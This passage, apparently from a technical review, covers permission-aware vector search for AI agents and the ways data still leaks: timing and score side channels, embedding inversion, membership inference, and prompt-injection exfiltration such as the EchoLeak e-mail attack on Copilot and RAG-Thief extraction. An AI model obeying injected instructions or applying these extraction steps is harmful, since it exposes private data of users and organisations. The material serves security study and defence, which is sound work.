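Zhong and colleagues tested Honeybee on PostgreSQL with pgvector, an extension that adds vector search. They used a million Wikipedia entries and two standard sets of image vectors, one with a million vectors and one with ten million. The permissions were synthetic, with 1,000 users and 100 roles in four patterns:

- In the tree workload, roles follow a company's hierarchy. A role inherits the permissions of those above it, and each user holds one role.
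- In the uniform workload, roles receive documents at random.
- Two layered workloads build each role from up to three job functions. Users hold up to three roles in one and up to nine in the other.

The baseline was PostgreSQL's row-level security, which in this setup searched one shared index and then filtered the results. Memory use is reported relative to that index, and recall was 0.95.

| Workload | Average share a user may read | Memory, one index per role | Memory, one index per role combination | Honeybee against row-level security |
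|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 3.6% | 3.5× | 3.5× | 6 times faster at 1.4× memory |
| Uniform | 5.4% | 3.8× | 74.9× | 1.3 times faster at 1.9× memory |
| Layered, up to 3 roles | 12.8% | 7.0× | 134× | over 2 times faster at about 3× memory |
| Layered, up to 9 roles | 28.5% | 7.0× | 408× | little to gain, even at 3× memory |

The tree workload suits Honeybee because most documents have few readers, and those readers are close together in the hierarchy. Honeybee nearly matched one index per role while using 84% less extra memory. With random permissions, no groups of roles have similar documents, so each split copies documents without separating much. In the last workload, an average user can read more than a quarter of the store, so filtering discards too little to justify copies. Row-level security was about as fast there as one index per role.

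The figure of 408 is hard to reconcile with the shares, because a thousand users who can each read 28.5% of the documents on average would need at most 285 copies of the store. Either number rules out separate indexes for that workload.

Honeybee's largest gain came with 100 results per query instead of ten, when it was 13.5 times faster than row-level security on the tree workload and used 1.24 times the memory. To return 100 results, row-level security needed a candidate list of more than 3,000 entries. An agent that puts five or ten chunks in a model's input is closer to the case with the sixfold speedup.

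These tests paired random queries with random users, so the queries were unrelated to what each user could read. Real support questions are mostly about support documents, which helps a filtered shared index and would probably shrink Honeybee's lead.

Dividing a store without copying data gave inconsistent results. HQI, an older method that allows no overlap between partitions, was twice as fast as row-level security on the tree workload but 1.8 times slower on the last workload. It scattered a role's documents over many small partitions, and each query had to search them all.

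Separate indexes can share one copy of the embeddings. Zhong and colleagues also tried indexes that hold only their own links and point to a common table of vectors. With one index per role, this cut memory use from more than six times that of a shared index to about three times. But searches took roughly three times as long, because the software had to fetch each vector from a separate place in memory. The saving is larger for long embeddings. By their formula, sevenfold duplication would take about 1.2 times the memory of a shared index if each embedding had 1,536 numbers and the graph used 16 links per entry.

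Honeybee can also be combined with a filtered index. On the tree workload, ACORN indexes inside Honeybee's partitions were 3.5 times faster than a single ACORN index but used 20% more memory.

### Smaller building blocks in VEDA and EffVEDA

Honeybee's smallest unit is all the entries a role may read. Han and colleagues' VEDA and its faster variant, EffVEDA, start with smaller groups, each containing the entries that have exactly the same set of readers, as in the last row of the first table. Han and colleagues call each group an exclusive block. For the company's two agents, the blocks are 300 chunks that only the support agent may read, 1,800 that only the payroll agent may read, and 200 that both may read.

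Two operations combine the blocks. A copy duplicates a block into a group with fewer readers, all of whom may also read the block. Copying the 200 shared chunks into the payroll group stores 200 extra embeddings, but it gives the payroll agent a single index of 2,000 that is still pure and leaves the original block for the support agent. A merge joins two blocks and deletes the originals. Merging the shared block with the support-only block uses no extra memory and gives the support agent a pure index of 500, but the payroll agent must then search for its 200 shared chunks in that index, where λ is 3.

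VEDA makes copies first, each time choosing the one that saves the most search time per added vector, until the memory budget is used up or no copy helps. Then it merges blocks where that still reduces the average search time. It splits groups that are too small for a graph back into their blocks and scans those directly. It uses any leftover memory to copy readable blocks out of the most impure indexes.

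VEDA is slow because it recalculates the benefits after every step. EffVEDA works through the blocks once, starting with those with the most readers. Where it can, it copies each block into groups that divide the block's readers between them, then deletes the original, so each reader finds those entries in exactly one place. On a million vectors, EffVEDA planned the layout in under four seconds, compared with 77 to 1,339 seconds for VEDA.

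A query may still have to visit several indexes. Han and colleagues search the small blocks and pure indexes first, which yields k readable results and a distance threshold. They then search each impure index with a candidate list of normal length, and lengthen the list only if that index's k-th candidate is closer than the threshold. The search could skip the longer list in at least 68% of visits to impure indexes.

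Han and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets, using one role per query. VEDA and EffVEDA could use up to 1.1 times the memory of a single index. Building one index per role, which served as the ideal reference, took 5.3 to 15.1 times the memory of a single index. The table gives queries per second with the same normal candidate list of 100.

| Method | Image vectors (1 million) | Text, PAPER (2 million) | Amazon book reviews (212,000) |
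|---|---|---|---|
| One shared index, filtered afterwards | 24 | 5 | 33 |
| Honeybee | 163 | 60 | 373 |
| ACORN-γ | 1,290 | 285 | 1,502 |
| EffVEDA | 1,913 | 2,121 | 3,089 |
| VEDA | 2,024 | 3,010 | 3,158 |
| One index per role | 5,766 | 5,788 | 3,050 |

VEDA was 8.7 to 42.6 times faster than Honeybee, and EffVEDA was 8.5 to 32.6 times faster, averaged over candidate lists of different lengths. On the book reviews, both matched the speed of a separate index for every role while using about a fourteenth of the memory. On the image vectors, they were only about a third as fast as separate indexes.

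The lead over Honeybee may not carry over to other systems. A budget of 1.1 gives Honeybee little room, and its sixfold gain in Zhong and colleagues' own tests came at 1.4. Zhong and colleagues also report that Honeybee takes less than a minute to plan partitions for ten million vectors, while Han and colleagues measured 4,664 seconds for one million. Their policies and computers differed, but a gap that large suggests the implementation or its tuning differed too. The advantage over a filtered shared index is more believable, because it follows from purity and appears in both papers.

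### When one shared index is cheaper

A shared index suits users with broad access. Han and colleagues kept an additional index of the whole store for users whose combined roles covered more than 80% of it, which added a full copy to memory use. Even so, ACORN-γ was faster than VEDA in one of their two tests with multi-role users, at 3,056 queries per second against 2,065. VEDA was faster in the other, at 3,118 against 2,601.

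They chose to switch at 80%, but copies can stop being worthwhile well below that. In Zhong and colleagues' last workload, copies had little value when the average user could read 28.5%. On speed alone, the case for a separate index is weaker for a payroll agent allowed to read 20% of a large store than for a support agent allowed to read 5%.

A small store doesn't need copies either, since the database can directly scan the chunks an agent is allowed to read. Copies also help little when permissions are unstructured, as the uniform workload showed, unless the company can maintain one index per role.

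Past queries can also guide the choice of indexes. *SIEVE* (2025) describes a system that uses them to build the indexes that would have helped most within a memory budget, and always keeps one index of the whole store as a fallback. Han and colleagues found VEDA 2.2 to 5.6 times faster than *SIEVE* for single roles. A new agent also has no past queries, though its role is known from the start.

### What this means for agents

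Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Han and colleagues tested AI agents. Their users were synthetic permission records, so the consequences for agents are inference.

Running many agents in a few roles should take little extra memory, because memory use depends on how many roles may read each chunk, not on how many agents hold those roles. If the imaginary company starts 1,000 copies of its support agent, all of them can use the same index of 500 chunks. In Honeybee, adding a user with an existing role adds at most one line to the routing table.

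Separate indexes take a lot of storage when each agent has its own selection of shared documents. If 1,000 agents could each read a different 5% of the store, their indexes would hold the equivalent of 50 copies of it. For 10,000 chunks with embeddings of 1,536 four-byte numbers, those copies would take about 3 gigabytes, which an ordinary server can hold. For a million chunks, they would take about 307 gigabytes, before counting any links.

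Private memories are different because they don't overlap, and separate stores take extra space only when they hold copies of the same items. If 1,000 agents each keep 1,000 notes that no other agent may read, separate stores hold a million notes in total, the same as a shared one. Each store is small enough to scan in full. In a shared index, every agent would have an authorised share of 0.1% and an inflation factor of 1,000. For speed and memory alone, it makes sense to give each agent a store for its own notes and let it search company documents through an index for its role. The software would run both searches and keep the nearest results from the two.

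Temporary roles could undo some of the savings. A cautious company might create a new role for every task, limited to the documents that task needs. Zhong and colleagues found that Honeybee could handle a few new roles without slowing down, but when they added six, queries were slower than after a full rebuild. A company that creates roles every hour would have to rebuild often. With EffVEDA, a full build of a million vectors took 36 to 95 seconds, depending on the memory budget.

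Agents also write far more often than the people who maintain a document library, and copies add work to each write. In VEDA, a new entry must be added to every group that holds its block, and a deletion must be made in all of them. Han and colleagues describe how to make such updates without a full rebuild, but they did not measure them and list handling a steady stream of new entries as an open problem.

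## What leaks when the permission filter works

A shared index saves memory, but a search through it also goes through entries that the requester isn't allowed to read. Even if the filter keeps all of these entries out of the results, they may still affect the search time, the number of results and their scores. Someone who can send enough queries can use these side channels to work out what the hidden entries contain.

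### How response time reveals hidden rows

In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) recovered whole records from databases whose permission filters worked correctly. Their attacker is a legitimate user who can choose queries and see the permitted results, but can't bypass the filter or read the disk.

Their first target was row-level security in PostgreSQL. Normally, PostgreSQL applies the permission rule to a row before it evaluates the user's search condition. This blocks tricks such as a condition that divides by zero when it meets a particular hidden value, which would reveal the value through an error message. But it often stops the database from using an index, so each query has to read the whole table. PostgreSQL therefore makes an exception for simple operators such as "equals" and "less than", which have no such visible effects. With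 these, it may look up the matching rows first and apply the permission rule afterwards, which is post-filtering. The response time is then roughly

time to search the index + time to check permission for every matching row

and the matching rows include hidden ones.

Suppose the company keeps salaries in such a table, and a support worker who is allowed to see only their own salary searches for anyone earning 48,200. The search returns nothing whether or not a colleague earns that amount. But if a colleague does, the database has to check that row before rejecting it, so the response takes slightly longer.

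Earlier attacks tested one value at a time in this way, which is impractical when there are many possible values. Espiritu and Cash tested ranges instead. If a salary is between 0 and 999,999, one answer shows whether it is at least 500,000, and each further answer halves the remaining range. Ten answers narrow it to about 1,000 possible values, and 20 identify it exactly, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The answers have to be reliable, since one wrong answer rules out the true value. If each answer is right 99% of the time, all 20 are right in 82% of searches. At 99.9%, all 20 are right in 98%. The attacker can then combine conditions on several columns to find out which values belong to the same person.

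The test database held a million patients at 10,000 clinics, and each doctor could see only the patients of one clinic. On an idle server, an attacker who measured each query once could distinguish hidden rows from nonexistent ones almost without error over 100,000 trials. When other users kept the processor 95% busy, accuracy fell to 96.4%, but measuring each query four times raised it to about 99.9%. Moving the attacker about 3,000 kilometres away made little difference while the server was idle.

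These figures are for a permission rule that looks up the doctor's clinic in a second table, much as a role-based policy looks up roles. A rule that compares each row with a setting in the user's session takes less time to check, so it gives the attacker a weaker signal. On an idle server, accuracy was 73% with one measurement and 96% with eight. On a busy server, accuracy with eight measurements was only 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

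The full attack recovered 99.99% of a million social security numbers in two and a half hours, using 40 million queries. Testing all billion possible numbers would have taken an estimated two billion queries and 70 hours. In a separate test, Espiritu and Cash started with the values in each column and rebuilt the rows of 100,000 patients without error in just over an hour. Disk encryption didn't help, because the database works on decrypted data in memory.

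A limit on the number of queries would slow bulk theft, but an attacker needs only about 30 tests to recover one nine-digit number. The attack also works only if the user can send suitable queries. A customer who can only chat with the support agent is much less able to do this than an analyst with direct access to the database.

Espiritu and Cash propose a fix for rules that depend on one simple attribute, such as the clinic. The index sorts rows by clinic first and by the searched value second, and the permission rule is written so that the database can use this order. A search then scans only the user's own rows. With both changes, the attack's accuracy fell to between 49% and 53%, but either change alone left it at 100%. The fix doesn't suit rules with complicated logic for each row, and tables with many searchable columns would need many such indexes.

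### Recovering text from search scores

The second target was document-level security in Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two related text search systems. Their keyword scores give rare words more weight. If n of the N documents contain a word, its weight is

log(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

When weighting a word, the systems count all documents, including those the user may not read. Suppose a user adds a document containing the word "redundancy" to a store of 1,000. If no other document contains the word, its weight is 6.50. If one hidden document does, the weight is 5.99, and the user can see the difference in the score of their own document.

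This test was already known, but it works only for words the attacker thinks to try. Espiritu and Cash found a similar effect in searches that complete a half-typed word. The score depends on whether any stored word begins with the given letters, so an attacker can recover an unknown word letter by letter. A random password of eight lower-case letters has about 209 billion possibilities, but finding it one letter at a time takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 tests.

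Some stores also index runs of up to four words to suggest results as the user types. The same tests recover these runs, and an attacker can join overlapping runs into longer passages. Espiritu and Cash tried this on e-mails from the Enron collection.

| Hidden e-mails | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27,000 | 12 seconds |
| 10 | 561,000 | 4 minutes |
| 100 | 6.0 million | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 31.8 million | 6 hours |

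At every size, the attack recovered every indexed word and run of words without error. The passages rebuilt from ten e-mails had gaps and ran into one another, but their meaning was clear. Espiritu and Cash call these conditions a best case because the attacker could add documents, the index was not split up, and nobody else changed it during the attack.

One remedy is to calculate word weights only from documents the user may read, or from a public collection. This stops the test for whole words but not the test for beginnings of words, because each hidden word that matches still adds to the score. To stop both, the system also has to ignore hidden words when it completes a half-typed word. Espiritu and Cash informed all three developers in January 2026. Elastic, which makes Elasticsearch, considered the problem low priority, and the other two acknowledged the report.

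### What carries over to vector search

Espiritu and Cash attacked SQL queries and text search, not nearest-neighbour search, so the consequences for vector databases are partly inferred. Part of the risk should carry over directly to pgvector, which stores embeddings in a PostgreSQL table alongside ordinary columns, such as a customer number or a date. If users can filter on those columns, the timing attack should work on them as it does in any other table.

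Stores that combine keyword and vector search also leak information about hidden documents through keyword scores if they calculate word weights across all tenants. The vector scores don't leak this way because cosine similarity depends only on the query and the document being scored, so adding or removing a hidden document doesn't change any other document's similarity.

It is less clear whether query timing leaks information. EnterpriseDB's *Securing pgvector* warns that a nearest-neighbour query under row-level security still traverses the index, and Han and colleagues showed that the search needs a longer candidate list when more of the index is unreadable, so hidden entries can affect how long it takes. But a nearest-neighbour search always matches something before filtering, because some entries are always nearest. A slow search might reveal that there is a lot of restricted text near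 a topic, but not what the text says. No published experiment appears to have tested such an attack on a vector index.

The closest measured case is a semantic cache, which stores earlier questions and answers and reuses an answer when a new question is similar enough. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) describes how a cached answer arrives in milliseconds while a new one can take seconds. If several users share the cache, an attacker can use this difference to infer what others have recently asked. *Mirage* (2026) explains a related problem in language model servers, which often keep the processed beginnings of earlier inputs and respond faster to a new input with the same beginning. A permission filter on the vector database does not affect either cache.

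The number of results can also leak information. Mixpeek, which sells retrieval software, gives the example of a search that finds 20 matches, removes seven and returns 13. The user can tell that seven hidden documents matched. In the imaginary company, a customer who gets several results for most questions but none when asking about redundancies has reason to suspect that there are restricted documents on the subject.

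A pure index contains no hidden entries, so it avoids the channels that depend on them. Espiritu and Cash likewise conclude that, for text and SQL databases, giving each tenant a physically separate index closes the channel completely but means managing more indexes.

### Turning embeddings back into text

An attacker who copies the vectors can use embedding inversion to reconstruct the text behind them, without querying the database. Companies that store only embeddings with a cloud provider and keep the text elsewhere therefore can't safely assume that the text is unreadable.

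The first attacks recovered the words of a text but not their order, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). In 2023, Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, which recovers the order as well. One model makes a first guess at the text from the embedding. The attacker embeds this guess with the same embedding model the victim used, and a second model revises the guess to bring its embedding closer to the stolen one. The attacker repeats these steps until the match stops improving. In its best setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

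In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained the same attack on two newer commercial embedding models and an older open one. They tested it on 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories, allowing up to five revisions. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding model | Health questions and instructions | General instructions |
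|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base (open) | 14.8% | 11.1% |

These rates don't show that embeddings have become safer since 2023, because the texts and the attack settings were different. Inexact reconstructions were often close in meaning to the original texts, though Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often they kept names or numbers. The health texts may have been easier to recover because many follow patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...". Code was the hardest to recover. Training the attack against the OpenAI model took about 62 hours on five graphics cards.

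The texts were about as long as the one-sentence notes agents write for themselves. Document chunks are usually several times longer, so an agent's memories may be easier to reconstruct than its documents.

Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, from 2025, which trains a text generator on the attacker's own embeddings and then learns a linear map from the victim's embeddings to the attacker's. Zero2Text, from 2026, needs no training; a language model proposes sentences, and the attack keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. All the attacks that *Embedding Inference Attack* compares require either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Access is often easy to get, because anyone can buy it for a commercial embedding model.

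ChromaDB, FAISS and Weaviate can mark an entry as deleted but leave its vector in the index. In *Ghost Vectors* (2026), which tested all three, researchers read such vectors straight from the index files, bypassing the query interface, and fed them to vec2text.

A company can also store embeddings of questions about its documents instead of embeddings of the documents themselves. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) uses a language model to write several questions about each document and scatters the questions' embeddings across the database. An attacker who knows this has to find the embeddings that belong to the same document, reconstruct the question behind each one and then guess the document from the questions. This makes the attack longer, but the questions can still reveal what a document is about.

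### Testing whether a document is in the store

An attacker who already has a text may only want to know whether the store contains it. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, calls this membership inference. The answer alone can be sensitive, for example if the store holds patient records or complaints against a manager. *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024) applied the attack to RAG.

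In the usual version, the attacker asks the system about the text and looks for signs in the answer that the text is stored. This works only for entries that the agent is allowed to read, because the filter keeps other entries out of the model's input. But the agent's permissions can be wider than the user's. The support agent is allowed to read notes about every customer, so one customer could test whether another has complained, even when the filter works correctly.

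Side channels extend membership inference to entries that the agent isn't allowed to read. The timing test on PostgreSQL checks whether a value exists in a hidden row, and the score test on Elasticsearch checks whether a word appears in a hidden document. Both were almost always right under favourable conditions, and they don't depend on what a language model includes in its output.

### Permissions built into the vectors

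Some systems build permissions into the vectors with anchors, secret rotations or both. Nouyep and colleagues cover both techniques with one formula, which turns an embedding e of length 1 into

[Re ; Ma]

Here R is the rotation, a is the policy's anchor scaled to length 1, and M is the anchor's size. Rotating two vectors together doesn't change the angle between them, so the product of a transformed query q and a document under the same policy is

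(Rq) · (Re) + M²(a · a) = q · e + M²

For a document under another policy, with rotation R′ and an anchor a′ at right angles to a, it is

(Rq) · (R′e) + M²(a · a′) = (Rq) · (R′e)

Cosine similarity divides both products by 1 + M², which doesn't affect the order. The first product is at least M² − 1 and the second is at most 1, so the anchor guarantees the right order if M² − 1 > 1, which is the condition M² > 2.

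With M = 1.5, for example, the least similar permitted document scores 0.38 and a forbidden document can score at most 0.31. With M = 1, those limits are 0 and 0.5, so a forbidden document could rank first. But a very large M pushes the permitted scores too close together. When Nouyep and colleagues set M to a billion, the scores became numerically indistinguishable and Recall@10 fell to 0.02.

Giving each policy its own secret rotation can work without anchors. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two randomly rotated vectors are nearly always almost perpendicular, so forbidden documents score near zero. A mix-up is unlikely but still possible with this method, and adding an anchor rules it out.

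Without access control, 86% of the chunks returned from a medical collection with nine policies were unauthorised. Every method tested cut this to zero. Recall@10 rose from 0.28 to 0.44, the same as with a perfect pre-filter.

The methods did not keep the embeddings secret from an attacker who had some of the originals. A rotation is a linear operation, so each number in the transformed vector is a weighted sum of the numbers in the original. An attacker with enough pairs of original and transformed embeddings can find the weights by least squares. For embeddings with 1,024 numbers, this generally takes 1,024 independent pairs. Real embeddings require fewer because they vary mostly in relatively few directions. In these tests, 291 directions accounted for 90% of the variation.

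Nouyep and colleagues counted how many pairs an attacker needed before the attacker's searches returned at least eight of the ten correct results. They tested three published methods: Trans-RAG, which uses secret rotations and adds noise; key-parametrised augmentation, which uses anchors and one rotation for all policies; and distance-comparison-preserving encryption (DCPE), which scrambles vectors but roughly preserves which of two vectors is closer to a third.

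| Method | Pairs to recover embeddings (384 / 1,024 numbers) | Pairs to forge a query (384 / 1,024 numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-RAG | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,800 |
| Key-parametrised augmentation | 300 / 300 | 300 / 300 |
| DCPE | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,200 |
| Trans-RAG and augmentation together | 200 / 400 | 500 / 1,800 |

Noise made the recovered embeddings less exact but hardly changed the number of pairs the attacker needed. Forging a query for another policy usually took more pairs, because the attacker had to reproduce the secret transformation well enough to find that policy's real documents. Forging was easiest with key-parametrised augmentation. Its shared rotation let the attacker learn from documents they were allowed to read, and one pair from the target policy then revealed the anchor.

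These attacks depend on strong assumptions. The attacker needs pairs from the target policy, which Nouyep and colleagues assume a user gets by colluding with the database provider. The attacker must also get a forged query to the database without going through the trusted server. Authenticating queries would block that step, and changing the secret transformation regularly would limit how many pairs anyone could collect. Nouyep and colleagues did not turn the recovered embeddings into text, but an attacker could try vec2text on them.

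The provider, acting alone, could still learn which documents shared a policy. An ordinary clustering program sorted the transformed vectors by policy almost perfectly, without any keys or pairs. For the imaginary company, this would reveal how many documents belong to payroll and which ones, but not their contents. Unprotected embeddings don't reveal this because they contain no information about the policy.

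### Searching encrypted vectors

Encryption can protect the vectors from a provider or a thief, but not from a compromised agent, which receives decrypted results like any other authorised user. Hiding the vectors from the provider is difficult because it has to find the nearest ones without reading them, and the search itself reveals some information.

DCPE makes fast search possible by leaving rough distances intact. According to *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Range Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026), a server with an HNSW index built this way learns every link in the graph and the distances between all the encrypted vectors, so it can tell which documents resemble each other. Each search reveals more. *MESS* (2026) distinguishes three things to hide: the stored data, the entries that one search touches, and whether two searches are the same or related.

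*More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attacker who runs the server can learn just from seeing which record numbers each query returns. Records that often appear together are probably about the same subject, so the attacker links them in a graph. The strength of each link is the number of queries that returned both records divided by the number that returned at least one of them. If two records appeared together in two queries and one appeared without the other in a third, the strength is 2/3. The attacker then divides the graph into groups and tries to name the subject of each.

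The main test used 2,000 queries that each returned 100 records. The attacker knew either the rough size of each category or the correct labels of 1% of the records. The table shows how many of the remaining records the attack labelled correctly.

| Records | Categories | Always guessing the largest category | Attacker knows category sizes | Attacker knows 1% of labels | 1% of labels, with DCPE |
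|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 4 | 45.1% | 66.9% | 84.3% | 84.2% |
| Yahoo questions | 10 | 31.8% | 36.1% | 64.9% | 64.7% |
| Medical exam questions | 21 | 9.6% | 7.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| Images | 100 | 5.3% | 1.9% | 27.8% | 27.1% |

DCPE barely reduced the success of the attack with known labels, even though it made the search miss about a quarter to a third of the true neighbours. An attacker who knew only the category sizes was much less successful, and did worse than guessing on the last two collections. The attack also identified the subject of 87% of the queries about news, so it could reveal that a user is asking about a certain disease, though it doesn't recover any text.

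With 1% of the labels, an attacker needed to observe only 100 queries to label 80% of the news articles seen. Replacing record numbers with fixed pseudonyms is no defence, because the same pseudonyms still appear together. When Zhang and colleagues simulated changing the pseudonyms after every 50 to 500 queries, the attack became much weaker, unless the attacker could recognise the labelled records after each change.

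Stronger encryption has a similar weakness if the search skips part of the store. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. But comparing an encrypted query with a billion vectors is slow, so the method in *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU* (2026) searches only some clusters of vectors. The server sees which clusters each query opens and can gradually work out which clusters are close to each other.

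Oblivious RAM hides these patterns by moving data around and adding decoy reads, so that the sequence of reads doesn't depend on the query. This extra work makes searches slower and more expensive. *ONYX* (Rathee, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Compass, the leading system of this kind, takes over a second per search of ten million vectors and handles about 100 queries per dollar. The paper's own system, Onyx, takes about 12 milliseconds on an index of 20 million vectors and handles more than eight million queries per dollar.

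Much of this improvement comes from trusting hardware. Compass runs the search on the user's computer, which must exchange data with the server over the network. Onyx runs it in a protected part of the server's processor and hides only the reads from disk. Rathee and colleagues exclude attacks on the processor, including attacks that exploit its caches or measure search time.

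## When the agent is authorised and the data still gets out

A company can lose entries that a permission check correctly released, as well as withheld entries exposed by side channels and stolen embeddings. The payroll agent is allowed to read 2,000 chunks, and once a chunk is in the model's input, the database can't control where its contents go. How much data is at risk depends first on whose permissions the database checks when a person asks the agent a question.

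### Whose rights a query carries

Suppose a payroll clerk is allowed to read 50 chunks in the imaginary company's store. Forty of them, such as the pay calendar and the clerk's own payslips, are among the 2,000 chunks the payroll agent is allowed to read. The other ten are pages of a supplier contract, which the agent's role doesn't cover. The clerk asks the agent about overtime pay, and the agent searches the store.

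| Rights the query carries | Chunks within reach | Of these, chunks the clerk may not read |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 2,000 | 1,960 |
| The clerk's | 50 | 0 |
| Only what both may read | 40 | 0 |

The agent's own rights come from a service account, which is a login for software instead of a person. This is the easiest arrangement to build, because the agent opens one connection to the database and uses it for everybody. But when the agent answers the clerk's question, it can draw on 1,960 chunks that the clerk couldn't open directly, and only the model's instructions keep a colleague's payslip out of the answer.

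To use the clerk's rights instead, the agent has to prove to the database that it is working for the clerk. When the clerk logs in, the login server issues a token, a signed record that names the clerk and expires after a set time. The agent sends this delegated token with the search, and the database filters by the clerk's roles. The signature prevents the agent from getting another user's rights by writing that user's name into the request.

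With the clerk's token alone, the agent can also reach the ten contract pages, which have nothing to do with payroll. Intersected rights leave them out:

reachable = readable(agent) ∩ readable(user)

Adding another principal to the intersection can only narrow access, and the same formula covers a subagent that does part of the work. The database needs both identities, so either the token must name both the clerk and the agent, or the agent must also present its own login.

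Intersecting the agent's rights with the user's loses some of the speed of separate indexes. The payroll agent's index holds only chunks its role is allowed to read, but the clerk's search is allowed to return only 40 of those 2,000 chunks, an inflation factor of 50. Here the database can scan the 40 directly. In a store of millions, an index built for a role would often contain many chunks that a given user's search isn't allowed to return.

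Some work also needs the agent's wider rights. If the clerk has to report the total wage bill, an agent limited to the rights it shares with the clerk can't read the payslips it needs to add up. The company could provide a separate function that reads them under the agent's account and returns only the total. An overnight job has no user, so its service account needs a narrow role of its own.

### The confused deputy

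Security engineers call a program a confused deputy if someone with fewer rights can get it to use its own rights on their behalf. The payroll agent becomes one when it uses its service account to answer the clerk. The database can't detect the problem, because the request comes from a program that is allowed to read all 2,000 chunks.

Passing on the clerk's token solves this case because, as in the OGX tests, the wording of a question can't change a verified identity. The token doesn't help when the instructions come from someone other than the user. Suppose the finance director, who may read 9,000 chunks including all of the payroll agent's, asks the agent to summarise an e-mail from a supplier, and the model follows instructions contained in the e-mail. The resulting search carries the director's genuine token, so it passes the check under all three arrangements, even though it serves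 a supplier who has no rights in the store.

### How retrieved data leaves

Such an attack begins when outside text reaches the model. Microsoft (2025) notes that web pages, e-mails, shared documents and the results of tool calls can all carry this text, and that an attacker can hide it from people, for instance by making it white on a white background. If the model treats the text as an instruction, it searches for private data or picks some out of what the software has already retrieved. The data must then reach the attacker, and Microsoft describes four ways this can happen.

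- The model puts an image in its reply. The image's web address points to the attacker's server and contains the data, and the user's browser contacts that server to load the picture.
- The model writes a link with the data in its address. This works only if the user clicks.
- The agent calls a tool that sends the data somewhere the attacker can read, such as a public code repository.
- The attacker watches whether the agent calls a certain tool, which reveals one bit each time.

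### EchoLeak, an attack by e-mail

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their mailboxes, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes an attack on it in which the attacker only had to send an e-mail from outside the company. The victim didn't have to click on anything, only ask Copilot an ordinary question for which the search retrieved the e-mail. Ravia's team at Aim Labs discovered the flaw and named it EchoLeak.

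To make this likely, the team wrote a long e-mail covering many workplace topics, such as leave and staff induction. Details of Copilot's retrieval are not public, but if it splits e-mails into chunks, each topic gives the search another chance to find the attacker's text. The instructions told the model to put the most sensitive information in its input into the address of an image.

Several of Microsoft's defences should have stopped this. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, but the e-mail read like instructions to the employee and never mentioned an AI. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's replies, but it missed links written in an alternative format. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of those domains hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request. The e-mail also contained an instruction not to mention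 it, so the employee could not tell from the reply where the instructions came from.

According to Ravia, the attack could take anything in the model's input, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched for the user. The victim's permissions appear to have set the limit. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot shows results from a single index of an organisation's shared files, but only those that role-based access control already lets the user open. Microsoft also states in its training material for administrators that Copilot reads only data the user has permission to view. Neither Ravia nor Microsoft states outright that these checks held during the attack, but nothing in Ravia's account involves a file the victim couldn't open or another company's data. The attacker never logged in to Copilot, since only employees can use it. The read permissions and the login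 seem to have worked, while the controls on incoming text and outgoing addresses failed.

Ravia compares the model to a Unix program that runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it, a common form of confused deputy. In EchoLeak, an outsider used an e-mail to reach internal data through Copilot.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft completed a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it.

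Similar attacks came before and after. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes an attack, reported to Microsoft in early 2024, in which an e-mail made Copilot read other messages and hide their contents in a link. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* covers a later attack that sent data out through a web page preview. In June 2026, Varonis' *SearchLeak* showed that one click could make Copilot send out the victim's e-mails, meeting details and files. Microsoft has fixed that flaw too, according to its *CVE-2026-42824*. Each fix blocked particular ways of getting data out, but researchers kept finding others.

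### Extracting stored text with ordinary questions

An attacker who can talk to the agent directly doesn't need a hidden channel to get data out, because the agent's replies can contain it. Bodea and colleagues call this data extraction and consider systems with weak access controls or unfiltered output especially exposed. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual query as a phrase that steers the search towards one part of the store, followed by a request to repeat whatever the search found. RAG-Thief, an attack from 2024, uses a language model to guess the text before and after each chunk it has recovered, then uses those guesses as the next queries. This lets the attacker work through a knowledge base without knowing what it contains.

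*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) applied the idea to the memories of two agents. One answered clinicians' questions about health records by writing code, and the other shopped on a simulated website. Each agent's memory held 200 past user requests and the agent's solutions to them. For every new request, the health agent retrieved the four most similar past requests, with their solutions, as worked examples, and the shopping agent retrieved three.

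The researchers could only send requests to the agents. They asked each agent for the examples it had retrieved and told it to return them through an action it normally performs, such as typing into the shop's search box. Thirty such requests extracted 50 of the 200 stored requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. Without the instruction about how to return the examples, the totals fell to 36 for the health agent and 6 for the shopping agent.

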